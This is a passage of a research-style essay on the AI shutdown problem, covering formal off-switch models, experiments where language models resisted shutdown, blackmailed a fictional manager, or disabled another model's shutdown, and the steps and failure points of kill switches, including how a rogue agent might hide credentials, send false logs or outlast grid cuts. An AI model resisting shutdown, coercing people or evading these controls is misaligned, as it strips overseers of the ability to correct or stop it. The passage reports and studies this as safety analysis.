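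Whether the machine defers therefore depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. In the example with values of +10 and −20, suppose a careless supervisor allows every good action but stops only half of the bad ones. Deferring to her is worth 6, so the machine defers. A nervous supervisor stops every bad action but also 60% of the good ones. Deferring to her is worth only 3.2, so the machine bypasses her.

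This is worrying, because people in charge of a dangerous machine should be willing to stop it on suspicion. But if the bad outcome is a catastrophe, worth −2,000 instead of −20, acting at once is worth −392 while deferring to the nervous supervisor is still worth 3.2, so the machine defers to her. It would switch itself off rather than rely on the careless supervisor. A cautious person can therefore keep control when the stakes are high, as long as the machine recognises the danger and counts it as bad.

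Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a step in which the machine learns what the person likes. She sends it a list of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine estimates her tastes from the list, then decides whether to ask her about a new recipe. She sometimes chooses wrongly because she has trouble telling similar options apart.

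Benavoli and colleagues proved that when a person sometimes makes mistakes, the machine will defer to her only if it is uncertain about her tastes. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 imperfect choices. It never deferred when its method kept only a single best estimate of her tastes. Methods that tracked uncertainty came much closer to the best decisions. If asking has a downside, a machine that is certain will bypass even a person who never makes mistakes. The researchers conclude that developers should not build these systems on models that give no measure of their own uncertainty.

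A machine can also have a reason to bypass someone who makes no mistakes at all. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a person who asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

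| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she should stop it when her computer runs version 1.0 and allow it when her computer runs version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking, since it can lose at most 1, and waits only when it has the version 2.0 code, which could crash her computer. The best plan therefore has the assistant bypass her half the time, even though it shares her goal completely.

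If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself at no loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a little, sometimes makes the machine defer less. Bypassing her is harmless in the file example, but it also makes oversight harder. She cannot easily tell whether a machine is ignoring her because it knows something useful or because it has a different goal.

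In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether a machine would value the information it gets by deferring. The reasoning in the off-switch game resembles I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly.

Neth argues that AI systems might not meet these conditions. Developers might want a machine to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such a machine may sometimes avoid information because it might be misleading. Revising beliefs exactly is also so hard computationally that a machine may have to approximate it. If a machine allows for any chance that it will revise its beliefs wrongly, then in some situation it will do best to refuse free information.

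The machine might also misread the person's answer. Neth imagines an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if the assistant is sure to understand her. The difference is so small that the assistant would do better to book without asking if it mistook yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

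These are good objections to a guarantee, but they don't show that resistance is likely. A machine that refuses information in one unusual situation may still accept it in nearly all others, and the hotel assistant gains little from asking only because it is already 90% sure of the answer. Neth also points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. This makes both the off-switch game and his objections harder to apply to them.

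### Two theorems about resistance

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even if they have to give something up to do so.

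One of the theorems, which Thorstad discusses in detail, concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. Most agents can probably achieve more by staying on, so most would try to prevent a press.

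Several of the theorem's conditions are familiar rules of consistent choice. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Thorstad challenges the condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. Under this condition, the agent must be indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it interfered with the button.

Thorstad replies that when his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would prefer to eat it but drops it when Thorstad tells him to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. A request could change those preferences, partly because the request is evidence of danger.

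Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 to a machine, but a catastrophe would be worth −1,000. If it estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If people then urgently ask it to stop, it might raise its estimate to 5%. Carrying on would then be worth about −40, so it would do better to shut down.

A machine may also care about obeying people, in which case it would object to tampering with the button after a request, and the condition about tampering would not hold. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that developers need to train this dislike only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, which is a much stronger assumption than that it will sometimes fail to do what people want.

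Thorstad shows that the theorem alone is not enough to predict a catastrophe. But a request to switch off will change a machine's decision only if the machine counts the danger as bad. The agent that is drugging people would learn from the request only that somebody was about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume such indifference to human wishes, but says they would have to defend the assumption.

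The request may also give the machine little information if it knows more than the person making it. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine loses nothing by never deferring to a person if it already has all the relevant information she has. People will usually know more than a machine about their own wishes, but a very capable machine might still be confident, rightly or wrongly, that it understood the danger better than they did.

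In Thorstad's model, people also make their request before the machine decides whether to tamper with the button. But a machine could act earlier to prevent the request, just as a dog that always drops things when told may still learn to eat them behind the sofa. Thorstad says that a safe agent must not try to prevent requests. A habit of obeying requests would not stop a machine from preventing them, though caring about human wishes in general might.

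Thorstad also describes another approach, which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took in 2023. Training covers only some situations, so many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar roughly assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals. They then imagine putting the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other states it never encountered in training.

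Any goal that makes shutting down the best choice can be altered by swapping the value it gives to being off with the value it gives to another new state that the agent can keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training equally well, but staying on is now the better choice if the agent cares enough about future rewards. The more such states there are, the more goals make staying on the better choice. In a simple case with nine states where the agent could stay indefinitely, shutting down would be best under only about one goal in ten.

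This argument assumes that all the goals are equally likely, which Thorstad rejects. He asks us to imagine coming across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. Most people would leave it alone, even if they had never seen an albino snake, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. But if training taught an agent nothing about new situations, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal the albino snake as to leave it. Modern AI systems learn general concepts, such as theft, and can often apply them to new cases.

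Thorstad is right that training has more influence than the equal-likelihood assumption allows, but that influence could lead a model to either accept or resist shutdown. A model rewarded for finishing thousands of tasks might learn to stop when people ask, or it might learn to finish the task even when they ask it to stop. Thorstad agrees that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make models safer.

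### Agents with no preference for a longer run

Thornley's theorem also suggests a solution. It applies to agents that have a preference about whether the button is pressed, so an agent without one might have no reason to interfere. Thornley and others have proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such a delivery robot would prefer delivering ten parcels in an hour to delivering five in an hour, but would have no preference between delivering ten in an hour and a thousand in a week.

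In the model that Soares and colleagues studied, the reward was balanced, and one extra point for staying on was enough to give the agent a reason to resist. The delivery robot, by contrast, would still have no preference between the hour and the week even if the week brought a million parcels.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this kind of training in 2026. According to Thorstad, they used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Each run ends after a set number of moves, but the agent can lengthen it by stepping on a button.

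Cullen and colleagues wanted the agent to choose at random between short and long runs. They measured this with

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the chance that a run lasts l moves. If there are two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, and an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. They also wanted the agent to collect as many coins as it could in whatever time it had:

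Usefulness = Σ P(l) × C(l) / M(l)

Here C(l) is the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of length l, and M(l) is the average for the best possible strategy at that length. An agent that matches the best strategy at every length scores 1.

The reward used to train for both is reduced when an agent repeats runs of the same length, so the agent gains by varying how long its runs last. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

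However, these agents still use the button. With two possible run lengths, a perfectly neutral agent chooses the longer one half the time. The hope is that an agent with no preference for a longer run would not give anything up or harm anyone to get one. The agents' random choices on a small board are only indirect evidence of this, because an agent there has no person to deceive and few ways to resist.

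Thorstad's main objection is that the training imposes a high safety tax, meaning that the agent performs worse in exchange for being safer. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends its run and collects two coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. Both have a perfect Usefulness score, because each collects as many coins as it can for the length of its run. If the long run offered 100 coins instead, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent an average of 50.5.

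Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off with the money. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent makes the best of each possible run but ignores its power to choose a better one. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their Usefulness score differs from what people usually mean by the word.

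The loss can be large. With two equally likely run lengths, a neutral agent can miss up to half of the coins that an ordinary agent would collect, and with ten it can miss up to nine-tenths. The loss would be smaller in jobs where people decide how long the agent runs, since they could extend the run when there was more work to do. It would be larger for a robot that has to look after itself, because a robot with no preference between working for an hour and working for a week has no reason to recharge its battery.

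Developers would have to weigh this loss of performance against the chance that an ordinary agent would resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks pessimistic theories about resistance could lead them to give up performance for protection they don't need. But if they wait for clear evidence of dangerous resistance before accepting any loss, they may be unable to switch off the machine that provides that evidence.

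## What current models do when told they will be shut down

Researchers have tried to gather such evidence early, from models too weak to do much damage, by telling them that a shutdown is coming and recording what they do.

The first studies used questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would behave, because a model that has learned from human writing can give the reply people expect from a threatened machine, whatever it would do if it could act. Later studies therefore gave models a task and tools.

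### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known of these tests, which they first reported in 2025 and published in a later version in 2026. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message announced that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

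Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

A user who gives a model a list of problems and then announces a shutdown has given it conflicting instructions. The model might keep working because of something like a drive to stay in operation, or because of ambiguity about which instruction takes priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to distinguish between these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025).

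In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect all the problems before it could hand in its answers, so shutting down partway meant failing the task. In 7% of 1,000 runs, the model went straight ahead with the request that would shut it down. The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the other 93% were not all sabotage.

When the researchers warned the model in advance that it must comply with a shutdown message, it complied at once in 84% of runs. When they also explained what it should do and said that shutdown took precedence over everything else, the figure rose to 100%. It stayed there even when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one, which should have provoked a survival drive if there was one. The same instructions worked every time on o3 and o4-mini.

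A thousand runs without a failure don't prove that a model never fails. A model that fails in 0.3% of runs has about a one-in-20 chance of completing a thousand runs without a failure, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

The researchers also removed the conflict by announcing the shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers. All three models then complied every time, even with the original instructions. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour more simply than a survival drive did, and that the behaviour pointed more to a risk of accidents than to models pursuing their own agenda. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test, so small differences in wording evidently matter a lot.

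This is good evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake. It is much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a robot that avoids its off-switch only to deliver coffee would also let itself be shut down once it had delivered the coffee. A reader commenting on the report made a similar objection, arguing that the models do work out that preventing a shutdown would help them, but currently give explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that the results require only a narrow version of this reasoning, in which a shutdown would interrupt the task a user has set. Training might also have produced a general tendency to stay in operation, but this test provides no evidence of it.

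### Choosing between oneself and a successor

Removing the unfinished task is one way to test for a more general tendency toward self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model considered the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the installed system when it played that role, but recommended replacing it when it played the replacement.

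A model that judged only by the scores would have a rate of 0%, and one that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, since it would give each of the two answers half the time. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%, and GPT-5.2 reached 61%. Models in the installed role often invented costs of switching, then dismissed the same costs in the other role. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 percentage points better, which left the most room for argument. Longer reasoning usually reduced the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of only 3.5%, so capable models do not inevitably have the bias.

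The inconsistency is real, but it need not come from self-preservation. A barrister who argues for whichever side hires her would have an inconsistency rate of 100%, for reasons unrelated to her own survival. Likewise, a model assigned the role of the installed system may argue for that system because the role calls for it.

Models have also protected other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good interactions. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said that the prompts did not stress finishing a task, so pressure to finish explains this result poorly. Self-preservation also explains it poorly, because a different model was facing shutdown. Models may have learned from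 human writing how allies treat each other, but the rate alone cannot establish this.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

In another well-known study, published in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would harm somebody to avoid replacement. In one scenario, which The Decoder describes, a model handling a company's email learns that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 wrote to him, threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, though nobody had told it to do anything malicious.

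Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

The researchers designed the situation behind these rates to make misbehaviour attractive. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, they gave the models business goals, discouraged them from discussing the threat with human colleagues and supplied a way to reach the goals by misbehaving. The 96% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail its manager. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not observed the behaviour outside tests. It also cites Palisade's caveat that current models cannot plan independently well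 enough to preserve themselves in any meaningful way. That caveat is weaker now that agents can complete about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The reasoning that models wrote before they turned to blackmail resembles the coffee argument. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, that blackmail was an ethical grey area, and that the affair gave it the best leverage. It gave the threat to its goal as its reason for acting, though written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts.

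### Where the behaviour might come from

Palisade's researchers suggested that rewarding models for solving mathematics and coding problems could be part of the reason some resist shutdown, since a model that gets around obstacles solves more problems and earns more reward. This training doesn't necessarily teach a model to treat a shutdown differently from other obstacles.

Experiments that changed the models' instructions fit this explanation. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), every model under threat chose risky actions more often when its instructions included a sentence calling fulfilment of the mission "the most important thing". According to Fortune, a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not emphasise goals in this way, and that businesses almost never write prompts that do. But the models in *Survive at All Costs* also took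 more risks when the added sentence stressed their own value or long-term interests, so emphasis on the task is evidently only one of several triggers. None of these experiments varied the models' training, so they cannot show that rewards for finishing tasks caused the behaviour.

Some models may resist because they suspect a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle, which may lead a model to try to solve it. Google DeepMind found such remarks in 33% of the runs where the model did not comply at once. When the researchers told it beforehand to comply, it failed less often, but 89% of the failures included such remarks. Suspicion can also reduce resistance, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. A resistance rate from an obvious test could therefore be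 too high or too low.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, believe the model resorted to blackmail partly because it was imitating machines in fiction. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. The researchers think that in the fictional office, where this training gave little guidance, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character.

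To reduce the blackmail, they also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories can change how a model acts, but not that earlier stories caused the blackmail.

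Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training by reward was mostly not to blame, partly because behaviour kept improving when they continued that kind of training. But the exercises they used were meant to make the model harmless, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of rewards for mathematics and code.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch on text that differed only in its material about AI. They gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which would help a machine preserve itself, avoid shutdown or gain power. The model trained on ordinary web text chose that action 45% of the time. The model trained without most of the text about AI, including passages about villains such as HAL, chose it 31% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved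 AI raised the rate to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

The added documents described situations like those in the questions, so the researchers also asked questions that none of the documents were based on. On these, the documents about good behaviour still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about bad behaviour made no difference. After the researchers trained the models to be helpful assistants, the model given extra accounts of bad AI behaved better than the one given ordinary web text.

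Training text about AI therefore affects a model's choices, at least for a small model answering multiple-choice questions. The experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed news and research about AI, including warnings from safety researchers.

Shutdown resistance might also arise from training data that has nothing to do with AI. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject. The search found 6,575 such sets for eight kinds of behaviour, including more than 500 that made a model more likely to express resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets predicted their effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

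If experts can hardly predict such effects, a developer could introduce shutdown resistance without noticing. But these sets came from a deliberate search, which does not show how often they occur by accident. The tests also used small models that gave single answers, and there was nothing to switch off. Ye and colleagues suggest a milder explanation for much of the shutdown result. Extra training of almost any kind may make a small model answer questions about shutdown instead of giving its usual disclaimer, and some of those answers count as resistance.

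These explanations are compatible. A model could learn from rewards to finish its tasks, receive an instruction that leaves the priority unclear, and take its idea of what a threatened machine does from films. The evidence is strongest for conflicting instructions, because researchers could add or remove the conflict and see the behaviour change. The evidence about stories is also causal, but most of it concerns bad behaviour in general rather than shutdown.

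### The newest models

Anthropic reports that it has eliminated the blackmail. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the office test, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic's own experiments show why a perfect score on a well-known test can be misleading. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI refused similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues accept that even Opus 4.5 might take harmful actions in situations their tests do not cover.

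Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of agents working on programming tasks, interrupted each one with a request to stop, and observed how a model responded. Two of their three sets of records came from standard tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the third came from real developers' sessions with a coding assistant. They gave each model a way to verify that the request came from its authorised operator. This matters because attackers can plant false instructions in the files and web pages that agents read, so an agent that obeyed every request to stop would be easy to disable.

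Across 63,000 trials with seven recent models, non-compliance was rare, averaging 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 0.4%, although Grok 4 had been the model most resistant to shutdown in Palisade's test. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but nothing suggests that the problem has grown with each generation.

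The rates rose sharply on most models when the researchers took away the means of checking. They also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their work, and there the right response was to ignore the request. Biyani and colleagues obtained these results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Did not stop, could check the request | Did not stop, could not check | Stopped for a false request |
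|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real shutdown requests it could not verify, but it also ignored all but one of the fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both kinds. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution about who is asking, and developers can reduce it by giving operators a signature the model can verify.

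Caution does not explain all the failures to stop, since about 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine. Kimi K3, for instance, confirmed one scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. When warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions were closer to clerical errors, in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

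On Terminal-Bench, the reason models gave most often was doubt about the request, which accounted for 39% of failures. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in just over half of failures. Failure rates also depended on when the request came. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% when the request came early in the record to 6.1% when it came near the end, but Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. A developer who tested only one request at one point could easily miss a problem.

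The models may have recognised these trials as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged above 90% for the two standard tests. For the developers' sessions, the average was 79% once the stop request had appeared, about the same as for genuine records of AI use. This makes it harder to attribute the low rates in those sessions to models behaving well because they suspected a test, though the judges were not the models being tested.

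### From a test to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too. He denies that this is good evidence that models would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all criticisms of Palisade's study.

His first objection is that nothing in the study was harmful. A model that ignores a shutdown to finish some maths problems may still stop when people tell it that lives are at stake. This is a fair criticism of both Palisade's test and Biyani and colleagues'. The office test did involve serious harm, and many models caused it anyway, but the harm was to a fictional person in a scenario that left few other ways to reach the goal.

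Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. His warning is somewhat weaker now that *ShutdownMod* has found failures to stop in three settings. But the failures were much less frequent in those settings, and all three involved software work.

His third reason is that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. That is true only when the researchers had told the models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. His point still suggests that developers can fix the problem, since other companies' models responded well to the same instruction.

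Finally, Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in Google DeepMind's experiments. For everyday use this is the most reassuring of the four points, because an operator can write such instructions in advance. It is less reassuring about a machine that has learned to put its own goals above its instructions, since the tests mostly involve models that give weight to instructions. The tests also gave the models their goals openly, so they provide little evidence about a model that had acquired a different goal in training.

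Thorstad is right that these experiments do not show that models would resist in a catastrophe. They do show that language models sometimes keep working after a request to stop, though nobody designed them to, and that an unfinished task is a common reason. Training and clear instructions can make this rare, but a low rate in one setting does not guarantee a low rate in another. A low rate also matters more when more agents are running. Anthropic's busiest internal platform had 30,000 agents at work in August. If all of them received a stop request and 0.3% ignored it, 90 would keep working.

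Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could get a perfect score on their test by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. The test measures only whether a model cooperates, but an operator who controls the computer can end an instance without its cooperation if they know where it is running.

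## What would have to be switched off

Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, had to shut down an instance of her own agent because it was deleting her emails in bulk and ignoring her repeated instructions to stop. She could do so because she saw what was happening, knew which program was responsible and could reach it.

Ending an instance may not end its effects. An agent does much of its work through accounts on other computers, which it logs into with a credential, such as a password or digital key. Any other program that has the credential can keep using it after the instance has ended. The software company MuleSoft therefore sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that also blocks an agent's credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can use it to halt one request, one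 agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account.

### Six steps and how each can fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in order of escalation. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Step | Who would act | How it can fail |
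|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
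| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, owner of the building | Authorities must reach many private companies, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

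Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from a 2025 report by Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, on preparing for such emergencies. Loss of control in this sense differs from misuse by a person and from an ordinary breakdown, because in both cases authorities have an owner they can order to act.

The first step is already difficult. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

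Revoking credentials works better if operators prepare for it. Security specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommend giving each agent expiring credentials and an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. An agent with a one-hour key loses access within an hour even if everyone has forgotten about it. But an agent that has opened its own accounts can keep operating after its original key expires, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

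If only the developer has a model's weights, it can withdraw the model from all its customers at once, because their requests go through its computers. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which this doesn't work. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further as an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. The licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to stop the agent.

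Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also takes payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs showing normal activity.

In this scenario, the operator of the data centre could still switch off the rented machines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", since somebody only has to unplug a cable. If the operator refuses, a court could order it to switch them off, but that takes time.

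Authorities could also try to cut the building's network connections, which would stop the agent from reaching anyone outside. This has an advantage over cutting the power, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out may corrupt the logs that investigators need. But a large data centre has many connections run by different companies, and an agent may need only one of them.

Colgan and colleagues explain that all six steps could easily fail together, because a capable system could cause every failure. It could deceive the people who monitor it, persuade or threaten those who would order a shutdown, and break into the computers that would carry out the order. If each step failed one time in ten, all six would fail together only one time in a million, but only if the failures were unrelated.

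### Why cutting the grid supply is weak

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the grid supply "at best a weak backstop". Companies design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, and the equipment that keeps them running through a storm would also do so if a government cut the supply.

Batteries take over instantly when the voltage drops, according to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. The batteries hold only enough energy to cover a short disturbance or to keep the computers running until a backup generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps spinning and producing electricity until a diesel engine takes over.

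Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has an unusually high concentration of data centres, has had at least four since 2024:

| Event | What happened | Time on backup power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts of data centres left the grid after a line fault | Hours, for about 1,260 megawatts |
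| 17 February 2025 | About 40 data centres left after a line malfunctioned | Not reported |
| Summer 2025 | A fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County | Several days |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 megawatts left after a line failed | Up to 30 minutes |

The 2024 event shows how automatically data centres can switch to backup power. A part failed on a high-voltage line, and the grid's equipment tried several times to restore the line. The voltage dropped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. NERC found that many data centres had controls that counted these drops. Typically, after three drops within a minute, the controls moved the whole site to backup power and left it there until somebody reconnected it by hand.

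Blunt and Hiller report in *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) that the data centres that left the grid in February 2025 had been using more electricity than a million homes. The July 2026 event was the largest ever for PJM, the regional grid operator. According to preliminary findings in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

These times don't show how long the data centres could have run without the grid, because in July 2024 and July 2026 they left it without being cut off and returned when their operators reconnected them. The substation fire is a better guide because the grid supply was actually lost. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* attributes the figure of several days to Virginia's environmental regulator. A diesel generator can run for as long as it has fuel, so authorities trying to cut off a data centre's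 power would also have to stop its fuel deliveries.

Newer sites may depend on the grid even less. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large battery systems can supply a whole AI data centre for about one to four hours. Some companies are building their own power stations because the grid cannot supply them quickly enough, and a utility cannot switch off a data centre that it doesn't supply. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines for its sites.

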